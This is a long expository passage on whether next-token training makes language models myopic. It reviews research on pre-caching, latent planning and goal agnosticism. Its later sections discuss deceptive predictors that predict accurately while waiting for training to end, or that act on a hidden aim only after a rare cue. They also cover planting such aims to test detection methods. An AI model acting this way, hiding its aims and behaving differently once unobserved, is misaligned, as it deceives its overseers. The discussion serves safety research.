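Pre-caching reduces accuracy on the next token only if preparing for later tokens competes with predicting that token. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by separating the two tasks. Their transformer processes an extra placeholder token after every real token. The step at the real token stores information for later positions, and the step at the placeholder makes the prediction. Only positions shortly after a placeholder can attend to its hidden states. The training is not myopic, because losses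 at later positions still shape the stored information.

The new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters. The improvement grew from 0.042 nats in the smallest model to 0.068 in the largest. But the placeholders nearly double the computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control with the same extra steps in which the placeholder did both jobs.

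| Design, at 1.68 billion parameters | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.458 |
| Extra step, both jobs together | 2.410 |
| Extra step, jobs separated | 2.390 |

In the largest model, 0.048 of the improvement came with the extra step and 0.020 with the separation. The advantage over the control was between 0.019 and 0.021 at every size. This suggests a real but modest conflict between the two jobs, with no sign that it gets worse as models grow. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but three runs of each design at 131 million parameters, on half as much data, produced the same ordering.

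At the start of a text, predicting the next token may conflict with preparing for later ones. Many models learn to use the first position as an attention sink, which later positions attend to when no other position holds useful information. If the first token is always the same marker, the model can predict the next one only from how often texts begin with each word. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the gradient from this nearly uninformative prediction interferes with forming the sink, and proposes leaving the prediction out of the loss.

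### Trading present accuracy for later accuracy

Next-token training is not value-myopic because the off-diagonal terms can outweigh the diagonal ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that a model will use most of its computation to prepare for later tokens when the next token is easy. If the model predicts a hard problem later in the text, it may work on it throughout the easy words in between.

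Oesterheld's comment on that post, the source of the earlier two-token example, explains the trade-off using a model with three parts. A shared part, f, reads the context. A second part, g₁, predicts the first token from f's output, and a third part, g₂, predicts the second token from f's output and the true first token. Training adjusts g₁ for the first token only, but adjusts f for both. If f is too small to support both predictions fully, training may make the first less accurate to improve the second.

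Suppose each line of the factory's inspection log now begins with a sensor reading. As before, half of the parts fail, and one of eight equally common fault codes follows each failure. The network could use the reading either to predict with 80 percent accuracy whether the part will pass, or to work out which fault code would follow if it failed. It has room for only one of these calculations, and it can't do either one at a later step.

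| What the network works out | Cost of pass or fail | Average cost of what follows | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the part will pass | 0.722 | 1.5 | 2.222 |
| Which fault code would follow | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Myopic training favours working out whether the part will pass, because that helps predict the next token. Ordinary training favours working out the fault code, because the much better prediction later outweighs the worse one now. A network with room for both calculations could do both.

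Training doesn't reward steering in either case. A network that works out the fault code still does best to assign a probability of one half each to a pass and a fail, because its prediction doesn't change which parts fail, just as in the earlier version of the log.

The off-diagonal terms measure how a later loss responds to an earlier hidden state when the text is held fixed. They are part of the term in Schulman and colleagues' formula that improves the model's performance on a given text. The other term, which would change what text occurs, is still zero. Training is therefore still consequence-blind, although it is not value-myopic.

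Training rewards preparation only for later tokens in the same sequence. Gradients come only from losses within that sequence, so nothing that happens after it ends can reinforce a computation. The sequences were 64 tokens long in the GPT-2 experiment and 4,096 in the models of Monea and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers might be safer or easier to understand, since all their computation would go toward predicting the next token. If the trend in their Pythia runs holds, larger models would lose more accuracy from myopic training. A myopic model could still compute what might come later when this helps it predict the next token, as in the chess example.

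## How far ahead trained models plan

In next-token training, a network predicts each token from the true preceding text, so its mistakes don't carry forward and it loses little by failing to plan far ahead. One might therefore expect it to look a word or two ahead and seldom further. Researchers have tested this by searching trained models for latent planning, in which a model internally represents a later word or idea and shapes the words before it to lead there.

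### Why foresight helps with the present token

English writers have to choose "a" or "an" before they write the noun. To predict the article after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to guess the noun. If 60 percent of writers would continue with "an accountant" and the rest with "a bookkeeper" or "a clerk", the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 0.6.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, collected 458 descriptions of this kind, of which 105 call for "an". A model that predicted the article from this proportion alone would have an average loss of 0.78 bits on it, while a model that always predicted the noun correctly before the article would have no loss. Predicting the noun reduces the loss on the article itself, just as the benefit in the earlier chess example comes on the present move. Even myopic training would therefore reward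 this kind of foresight, though it does not reward pre-caching.

The benefit of planning ahead usually shrinks with distance. If a line of verse ends in "rabbit", the word just before it is more likely to be "starving", but the ending hardly affects whether the line begins with "His" or "And". Choosing the last word at the start of the line would therefore lower the loss only slightly.

### Why information about later words is not enough

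Many studies have looked for planning with a probe, a small classifier used to predict a later word from a model's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen argue that a successful probe does not prove that the model is planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many of the later numbers, though the model has nothing to plan. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

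Hanna and Ameisen count a model as doing latent planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that suit the later one.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of "Austin" to lead the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

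An experiment with children's stories shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe applied to the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3 8B. They then replaced all the hidden states at that position with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time. The words before the animal, such as "small" and "curious", would have suited almost any animal, so the models had little need to plan.

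### Planning the noun after an article

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to check whether models plan the noun in their "a" or "an" task. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that reproduce a model's feedforward steps using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as accountancy. The researchers traced how the features influenced each other and the output in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

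All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it correctly in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in sentences where they had correctly chosen it. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely in sentences where they had wrongly failed to choose it. Neither change had much effect in sentences that needed "a", the more common article and so the models' default.

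The smaller models failed even though they had the relevant knowledge. In another task, the models had to complete a sentence about how many animals were left after some had gone away. Smaller models often wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. Models with 8 billion or more parameters got both right.

The ability varied across languages. In Spanish, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese puts a measure word before many nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The weakest model then produced the new noun's measure word in 20 percent of cases, and the strongest did so in 52 percent.

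These models had all been post-trained. The base versions did slightly better at choosing "an" but worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Next-token training alone therefore seems enough for a model to take account of the word after next, though the researchers compared only the base models' answers and did not trace their features.

### Rhyming couplets

The main evidence for planning over a longer distance comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Lindsey's team gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, six tokens before the model completed the rhyme with "like a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the features for "rabbit",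 the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed to suit it, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It also rhymed, ending its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word. A good rhyme alone is therefore not evidence of planning.

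Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets on a larger scale, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time. It generally began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that marked the approaching line break caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to match.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new second line and the original one, and had the model finish each line while they kept strengthening the features for the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the new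 line than from the original one.

The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but the changes did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Anyone who tested only whether those words changed would have counted this as planning.

Some features worked over a shorter distance. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. About 10 percent of the largest model's continuations were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it with suitable phrasing.

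In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) extended the comparison to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. At the line break, their probes detected information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, even though the rhyme was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

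To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced hidden states from one couplet with those from another that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often this led four of the larger models to use the other couplet's rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
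| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which each bring in information separately within an attention step. The other models kept using information from the last word of the first line, which agrees with what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

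The patching results come from five pairs of prompts and concern only forward planning, since Ma and Rui did not test whether the words in the middle of the line prepared for the rhyme. Of these studies, only the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a whole line built towards its last word. That model had gone through post-training, so next-token training may not be the only cause.

### Planning in computer code

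Code often requires an early choice that makes sense only because of something later. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python exercises that the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They counted a case as planning if a feature favoured a later token that was absent from the prompt, and if suppressing that feature early on changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later token.

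By this test, the model planned in 13 exercises and improvised in 11. The method could not classify the other 36 as either.

In one exercise, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs, each a school subject and a mark, by the mark. Python counts from zero, so the mark, the second item in each pair, is item 1. The model wrote "sorted(marks", then a comma and the instructions for sorting. Features that favoured the "1" were already active when it chose the comma, eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket without giving the instructions and failed the exercise.

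This test is easier to pass than the one Hanna and Ameisen used for couplets, because it requires the tokens in between to change but not to fit a new target better. Strong suppression can also disrupt a model in general, a problem Nainani and colleagues reduced by excluding cases where the output became nonsense.

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 exercises in which the post-trained version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it planned. In one failure, the base model had features for both the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and suppressing the minus sign features led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues concluded that post-training improves a model's choice among plans but does not create the ability to plan. But the planning exercises may also have been harder in general, and the researchers had selected only exercises that the post-trained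 version could solve.

### A puzzle in which training misses the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to show that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to plan. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, they gave models a graph in which several paths lead away from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. A small version might have these three paths:

- S → K → D → P
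- S → B → M → G
- S → T → F → R

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, followed by the start, S, and the goal, G. The correct answer is S, B, M, G. During training, the model predicts each letter after seeing the correct letters before it.

| Answer so far | Next letter | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| S | B | Trace the path back from G to M and from M to B |
| S, B | M | Find the connection that starts at B |
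| S, B, M | G | Find the connection that starts at M |

Only the first choice requires planning. For the rest, the model only has to look up a single connection, because the training text has already supplied the right path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people.

A model that has learned only the shortcut has no loss on M or G. On the first letter, it can do no better than give each of the three paths a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.58 bits. The lowest possible loss on that letter is zero, so the objective rewards finding the right path, but learning how to find it is difficult. Once the shortcut works, the later letters provide no training signal for tracing paths backwards, and tracing only part of the way does not improve the model's guess at the first letter.

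When such a model generates an answer, it picks one of the three paths and follows it to the end, even if the goal is on another path. So it would solve only about a third of these puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that models trained in the usual way had learned to follow whichever path they started on.

They also tried training without the correct letters in the input, so the model had to work out the whole answer from the graph. This removed the shortcut, and some models then learned the task. A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), notes that the method worked inconsistently but still presents the successes as evidence that teacher forcing caused the problem.

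The puzzle's only hard step is the first. Human writing rarely concentrates its difficulty this much. A detective story spreads its clues over many pages, so a model can improve its predictions gradually as it learns to use more of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure could affect more complex planning tasks, but the puzzle alone does not show how often it happens in ordinary text.

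### Training on several tokens at once

Training a model to predict several future tokens from each position can weaken the shortcut. In the puzzle, the model would have to predict both B and M after seeing only S. It can find M by looking up the one connection that leads to G, then trace back from M to B. Training it to predict M therefore rewards part of the backward search.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in small models on similar puzzles. Counting the start and the goal, paths had four points in the short puzzles and six in the long ones. Both kinds of model generated their answers one token at a time.

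| Training | Short puzzles solved | Long puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 92% | 60% |
| Several future tokens | 88% | 85% |

Predicting several tokens helped considerably on the long puzzles, but on the short ones the difference was within the variation between training runs. Each puzzle had two correct paths, which made a lucky guess more likely than in Bachmann and Nagarajan's version, so the scores are not directly comparable.

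The same study measured how much information a model's processing of the prompt shared with its later predictions. In text generated from an artificial grammar, it shared about a fifth as much information with the prediction ten tokens ahead as with the prediction of the next token. In the short puzzles, the processing of the prompt shared more information with the second step of the path than with the first, which would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal. These results are correlations, so they do not meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat them as a direct measure of planning.

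In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue that next-token training forces a model to commit to one choice at every step without exploring alternatives. Results on the puzzles suggest that the model's hidden states can still contain information about some alternatives. When a model trained only on the next token solved a short puzzle, its hidden states for the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it did not use as with a wrong path. In the long puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45.

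A model that can predict several tokens at once is not always planning. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, researchers at Apple fine-tuned existing models to produce several tokens at once, and the models wrote code and mathematics nearly five times faster with no loss of quality. So a model can often guess the next few tokens together, but many of those tokens may simply complete a familiar phrase.

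Predicting several tokens makes foresight more useful, but the training is still consequence-blind, because the additional tokens also come from existing text.

### The look-ahead value inside a next-token prediction

The puzzle shows that training can fail to find a good plan, but next-token probabilities can express one. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* by comparing two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score R and makes its probability proportional to exp(R). A next-token model builds the text one token at a time. If neither kind has any limit on the functions it can compute, each can be converted exactly into the other.

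The conversion starts at the ends of the texts and works backwards:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s ∥ y)

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y), summed over every possible y

Here s is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and r(s, y) is the part of the score that y adds immediately. The look-ahead value V(s ∥ y) summarises the scores of everything that could follow y, and is left out if y ends the text. The probability of y is then exp(q(s, y) − V(s)).

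The sentence about financial records gives a tree with two steps, an article and then a noun. Suppose that exp(R) is 6 for "an accountant", 3 for "a bookkeeper" and 1 for "a clerk". All of the score comes from the noun, so the articles have immediate scores of zero. Using natural logarithms:

| Text so far | Possible continuations | Look-ahead value |
|---|---|---|
| … is an | accountant | log 6 = 1.79 |
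| … is a | bookkeeper, clerk | log (3 + 1) = 1.39 |
| … is | an, a | log (6 + 4) = 2.30 |

The probability of "an" is therefore exp(1.79 − 2.30), or 0.6. A model that used only the immediate scores would give each article a probability of one half, but the correct probability also depends on the nouns.

The same recursion appears in reinforcement learning, where it describes an agent that seeks a high total reward while keeping its choices varied. A next-token model can therefore behave exactly like an agent that plans for the whole text, without searching through possible continuations as it writes. But for a model that predicts human writing, the scores reflect how common each text is, so a high look-ahead value means the continuations are common, whether or not their results are good for anyone.

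The recursion does not show that a network calculates this value internally. We could instead give "an" an immediate score of log 0.6 and "a" a score of log 0.4, then score each noun by the log of its probability given its article. Every look-ahead value would be zero, and the probabilities would stay the same. So we can describe the same predictions with or without a look-ahead value, and only experiments on the network can show how it produces them.

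The proof is also compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result. In their puzzle, a perfect next-token model would give B a probability of 1, because the path to the goal goes through B. The proof guarantees that such a model exists as a mathematical function, but a network with a limited number of layers may not be able to compute it, or training may not find it.

### From a line of verse to a long task

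The distances in these experiments are short. The table shows how far ahead the affected word was and which of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions each result supports.

| Model and task | Distance | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | 2 tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | 6 tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B, sorting exercise | 8 tokens | Yes | Yes, on an easier test |
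| Gemma-3 27B, couplets | About 8 tokens | Yes | Not tested |
| Qwen-3 14B, couplets | One line | Yes, in some cases | Little sign of it |

Eight tokens of English is about six words. The plan for "rabbit" no longer mattered once the line was finished. An aim pursued across a long task would have to influence choices over thousands of tokens and lead the model to try a different approach when the first one failed. None of these experiments tested for such an aim.

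Planning in one task doesn't imply a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets. They think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how much planning reduces the loss and how much capacity the model has to spare. A model could become very good at planning rhymes without learning anything it could use to manage a project.

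A model can also follow a long plan without latent planning that far ahead. If a character in a story writes down five steps for a robbery, the model can reread the list whenever it predicts what the character does next. People can read the plan too, because it is in the text. Latent planning concerns safety researchers because it could let a model work towards something that never appears in its text.

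Planning generally increased with size in the Qwen-3 models, and the leading systems of 2026 are more capable than any model in these experiments. The short planning distances are therefore weak evidence about how far ahead those systems can plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model failed to predict it. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may increase that pressure, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

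## Whether the trained network shares the objective it was trained on

A network trained on next-token prediction could have a goal about the world, even though the objective favours no such goal and training does not reward steering the text. Training adjusts parameters until the loss is low, and networks that work in very different ways can reach the same loss. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to lower its log loss, an agent that cares about a stand-in such as correct grammar, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They write that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because it might do anything at all on prompts unlike its training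 data.

### The case that training produces no aim

porby, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argues in *FAQ What the heck is goal agnosticism* that some predictors have no aim of their own. porby calls a system goal agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world and is very unlikely to behave harmfully by default. The word "unconditional" allows for prompts. A thermostat that nobody has set does not favour any room temperature, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees does. Similarly, a prompt can make a goal-agnostic predictor write as a character who wants something, although the predictor without the prompt wants nothing.

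porby also distinguishes between performing Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities in light of evidence, and wanting to perform it. A system that only performs it turns text into probabilities and stops. A system that wanted to perform it might try to do as much as possible, and in the extreme case would take over the world's resources to do so. The two could assign identical probabilities to a page of text.

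One reason to expect the harmless kind is that training scores every output directly. A text of 4,096 tokens provides 4,095 comparisons between the model's probabilities and the token that came next. Natural selection gives much looser guidance, because it acts on an animal only through the number of offspring it leaves, and many motives can lead to offspring. porby calls this a sparse and distant reward, and finds it unsurprising that it produced humans who do not single-mindedly maximise their descendants. In next-token training, any motive that changed the predictions would raise the loss, and the next training step would push against it.

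Another reason is the variety of the training data. porby imagines a machine with a switch that selects either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine technically has no unconditional preferences, but nobody would want it. A language model is more like a machine whose switch has 10^500 positions, only one of which selects DevilBot. The prompt sets the switch, and typical prompts select ordinary behaviour.

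If porby is right, a predictor's workings should also be easier to study, because a goal-agnostic network, unlike a schemer, would gain nothing by disguising its internal computation. This holds only if developers never train on the internal representations, since that could reward the network for making them look harmless.

These arguments are persuasive about ordinary prompts, where an aim would have to affect the probabilities and training would correct it. They are weaker about the network's internal processes, because scoring outputs constrains what a network does, but many different processes can lead to the same output. They are also weaker about misuse. People don't choose prompts at random, so the share of switch positions that select DevilBot is a poor guide to how often people will select it. porby accepts the danger of misuse, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 percent,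 and attributes at least three-quarters of that to misuse.

### A misaligned predictor might not care about prediction

janus pointed out in a footnote to "Simulators" that a predictor with its own agenda might not want to predict text. If training went wrong and the network came to care about the consequences of its output, there would be no particular reason to expect it to care about prediction, even though people often imagine such a network rearranging the world to make text easier to predict.

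Natural selection favored humans who left more offspring, and this gave us a taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors survive but now often harms us. A network might likewise come to value something that correlated with good prediction during training, such as grammatical text, or something with no obvious connection to prediction.

A test for steering towards easily predicted text would detect a network with that goal, because its writing would become increasingly dull and repetitive. The test could miss a network with a different goal, whose writing might be as varied as a person's.

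janus's point also limits the consequence-blindness argument. That argument shows that training doesn't reward caring about consequences, so an aim would have to arise as a by-product. By-products are harder to rule out than rewarded behaviour, because the loss formula doesn't list them.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. He argued that people therefore underestimate what next-token training demands when they assume a model trained on human writing will become at most as capable as the humans who wrote the text.

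One of his examples is a web page that prints a hash before the text it was computed from. Suppose that text is a password of eight random lowercase letters. The writer chooses the password, runs the hash function once and pastes the result above the password. A predictor reading from the top has to work out the password from the hash. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, and if the hash function is good, there is no better method than trying them.

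| Order on the page | Hash calculations needed to predict the rest |
|---|---|
| Password, then hash | 1 |
| Hash, then password | About 104 billion on average |

A model that cannot do this search gives every letter a probability of 1/26, for a loss of 37.6 bits on the password. Log loss would reward any improvement on that, even one that takes far more ability than the person who wrote the page has. No real network will crack a good hash function this way, and Yudkowsky concedes the same about a similar example with large prime numbers. He argues only that the objective keeps rewarding ability past the human level.

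The example also shows how predicting differs from imitating. A system that only had to produce a convincing page could choose a password first and then print its hash above it, as the writer did. A language model that writes the page one token at a time would normally make up a random-looking hash first, and then be unable to find a password that matches it.

Less artificial text poses the same problem in milder forms. A scientific paper reports results that its authors did not know until they ran the experiment. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. Predicting someone's mistakes is also different from being prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man so well that she can play his errors on stage, even if she would not make them herself.

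Commenters objected that the post proves less than its title claims, because it shows that the training task is prediction but not that the trained network is a predictor rather than a simulator. Others disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than being a human. People also perform some of their tasks imperfectly, so a fair comparison would have to specify how well each task is done. The claim is defensible if it means only that human-level ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly, which still refutes the idea that human writing limits how capable a model can become.

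Short-sighted scoring doesn't undermine this argument, because greater ability lowers the loss on the next token. But the argument is only about ability. A network could be much better than people at inferring who wrote a sentence and still have no goals. An argument that such a network is dangerous would also have to explain why so much ability would come with a goal.

### Goals inside the computation

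Yudkowsky offered such a reason in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter restate it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. According to this argument, very good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about next. Those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the network that directs attention will recognise this and try to take control.

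Cohen and Hutter reply that "most goals" is too broad. Power is useful mainly for goals that take a long time, but an accurate prediction is needed almost at once. A plan to acquire more computers next year would not help a network choose between "accountant" and "bookkeeper" in the next fraction of a second.

Their main reply concerns how the attention-directing part would model the effects of its own choices, which it must do to choose well. A simple model covers only effects on the calculation in progress, such as whether attending to one word rather than another improves the prediction. A more elaborate model also covers ways the calculation could affect the world outside the computer, for example by disturbing the hardware. Both models may include detailed knowledge of the world, since predicting people requires it, but only the elaborate one includes effects of the part's own choices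 on that world.

Until the calculation finishes, its choices have had no visible effect outside the computer, so the simple model explains all past experience. A learner biased toward simpler explanations should settle on it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the connection adds complexity even if a good model of Earth already contains the computer. Choosing between actions means considering some that never happen, but a description of Earth contains only the choice that the part actually made. To work out what would follow from another choice, the part needs an additional rule for altering the computer's state.

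This is a good answer to the 2008 argument, but it depends on short-sighted scoring. The simple model is enough only because the part's job ends when the prediction is made. Computation in a transformer can also help with later predictions in the same text, but this extends the job only to the end of the sequence. The answer would not reassure us about a network that already had an aim in the wider world. Such a network would have a use for the more elaborate model, and its training data would contain many descriptions of how people read and act on language models' output.

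### Predicting well for the sake of a later aim

The deceptive agent on Hubinger and colleagues' list would be a network of that kind. Suppose a network acquires an aim during training, such as increasing the number of data centres, and knows enough about machine learning to infer that it is being trained. If it shifted its probabilities to promote data centres, the loss would rise and the next update would change its parameters, perhaps removing the aim. So the network predicts as accurately as it can and waits for a sign that training has ended.

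Its training loss could then match an honest predictor's. The proposed check for an aim looks for errors that all favour one outcome, and it would find none. porby's reason for expecting readable internals would also fail, because this network would have a motive to hide.

For the story to hold, the network needs an aim that reaches beyond the current text, although no gradient from later events can reinforce one. It must also understand its situation and recognise the difference between training and use. The aim then has to survive many further updates. Because the network's computation is limited, checking for the end of training would leave less for prediction, so training would slightly favour removing the check.

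Short-sighted scoring therefore makes the story less likely, because it gives no reward for forming the aim, but doesn't rule it out, because two networks with the same predictions get the same score. It also barely penalizes a network that acts on its aim only rarely. Suppose a network does so once in every million contexts, and there gives the true next token a probability of 0.001 when an honest model would give it 0.5. The extra loss in that context is about 9 bits, but this adds only 0.000009 bits to the average. If the network acts on its aim only in response to something that never occurs in training, such as news dated after the data was collected, the aim adds nothing to the training loss.

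Hubinger and colleagues nonetheless believe that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the prediction objective is so simple. They hope that a network can represent "predict the data" more easily than a complicated set of human values. An easier problem may still be hard, though. Simplicity also favours the honest predictor only if that predictor is simpler than a network that has a different aim and reasons its way to predicting well.

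### Predicting a dangerous author

A network with no aim of its own can cause trouble by correctly predicting what an author with an aim would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main danger of using predictive models, particularly when the predicted author is another AI and the user does not realise it.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the web, which developers then collect and filter. A prompt works like a frame from this camera. The model infers what sort of world would have produced the text and predicts what that world would produce next. The user can specify only what the text looks like, and text with a newspaper's name at the top might come from that newspaper or from someone imitating it.

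A small calculation shows how a request for excellent work can point to an AI author. A user writes the opening of a paper dated 2045 that solves a famous problem in AI safety. Suppose the model expects AI systems to write 10 percent of papers in 2045. It also expects one AI-written paper in ten to be this good, compared with one human-written paper in a thousand. The probability that an AI wrote this paper is then

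(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.92

If the model estimates that a quarter of those AI authors have harmful aims, there is a 23 percent chance that the text it continues comes from one of them, compared with 2.5 percent among all papers from 2045. The continuation may therefore contain whatever such an author would want safety researchers to believe.

Short-sighted scoring does not protect against this, because the model is doing what training rewarded. The argument assumes that the model extends its picture of the world to years it has no data from, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is uncertain whether models do this. As a remedy, they propose choosing prompts that make a trustworthy human the likely author. They also caution that when a model writes out its reasoning in steps, a user can trust it only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step.

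Cohen and Hutter give a general reason to expect imitation to be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had that control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. This argument is reassuring about a learner trained only to imitate people in situations like those in its data. But web text also includes stories about machines that take over and writing by real AI systems, so a base model has more than human behaviour to imitate.

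Cohen and Hutter also dispute a stranger version of the worry, which Paul Christiano published in 2016 and considers possible rather than likely. A powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings in another world, who broadcast imitations of human behaviour, hoping that a predictor will do just that. Once it does, the beings could insert a well-timed "mistake" to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some range of important and exploitable worlds. The predictor could instead use the hypothesis that the data comes directly from that range, which explains the same facts without the beings. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

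### What experiments on base models can detect

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on these possibilities, although they were designed to answer other questions. Cao, Valiant and Liang measured rising uncertainty in long rollouts, which is evidence against a strong wish for predictable text, but not against the other aims that janus allows for in the footnote.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that their base models chose misaligned actions much less often when the researchers removed discussion of AI from the training data or added documents about well-behaved AI. Most of the behaviour therefore looks like imitation, since an aim that arose independently of how AI was portrayed in the data should not have responded so strongly to these changes. But a low misalignment score on a questionnaire is not enough to distinguish a deceptive network from one that learned from good examples,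 because both would choose the acceptable answers.

A deceptive network could try to tell whether training had ended by checking whether the text in front of it was its own. G. and Lindsey found no indication in their measurements that the base version of OLMo-3 32B distinguishes its own text from other text. The model might still do so in a way that does not affect its uncertainty, or rely on something else, such as the date.

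Researchers could learn more from a base model if they planted an aim in it themselves. They could train one copy to promote some outcome only after a rare cue, while keeping its loss on ordinary text equal to that of an unaltered copy. Other researchers, who did not know the cue, would then try to identify the altered copy from its internal representations. Success would show that their method can find at least one kind of hidden aim, but the method might still miss an aim that arose unintentionally, because such an aim might take a different form inside the network.

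### The dispute over the word "simulator"

Some of the disagreement about what base models are comes from janus's name for them, "simulators". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a review of janus's essay "Simulators" that its core thesis was wrong. To him, a simulator works out what a system will do by modelling it forward step by step. He saw no reason to think that GPT-4 did this, and gave a hash printed before its source text as a case where forward modelling would not help.

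Habryka doubted the picture even for text that does imitate people, because a good imitation can involve a lot of thinking that the imitated person never did. An actor in a historical film, for example, thinks about the period and about which scenes will be hard to perform. If the plot has a problem, he may solve it with his own knowledge and then find a version that the character could have come up with.

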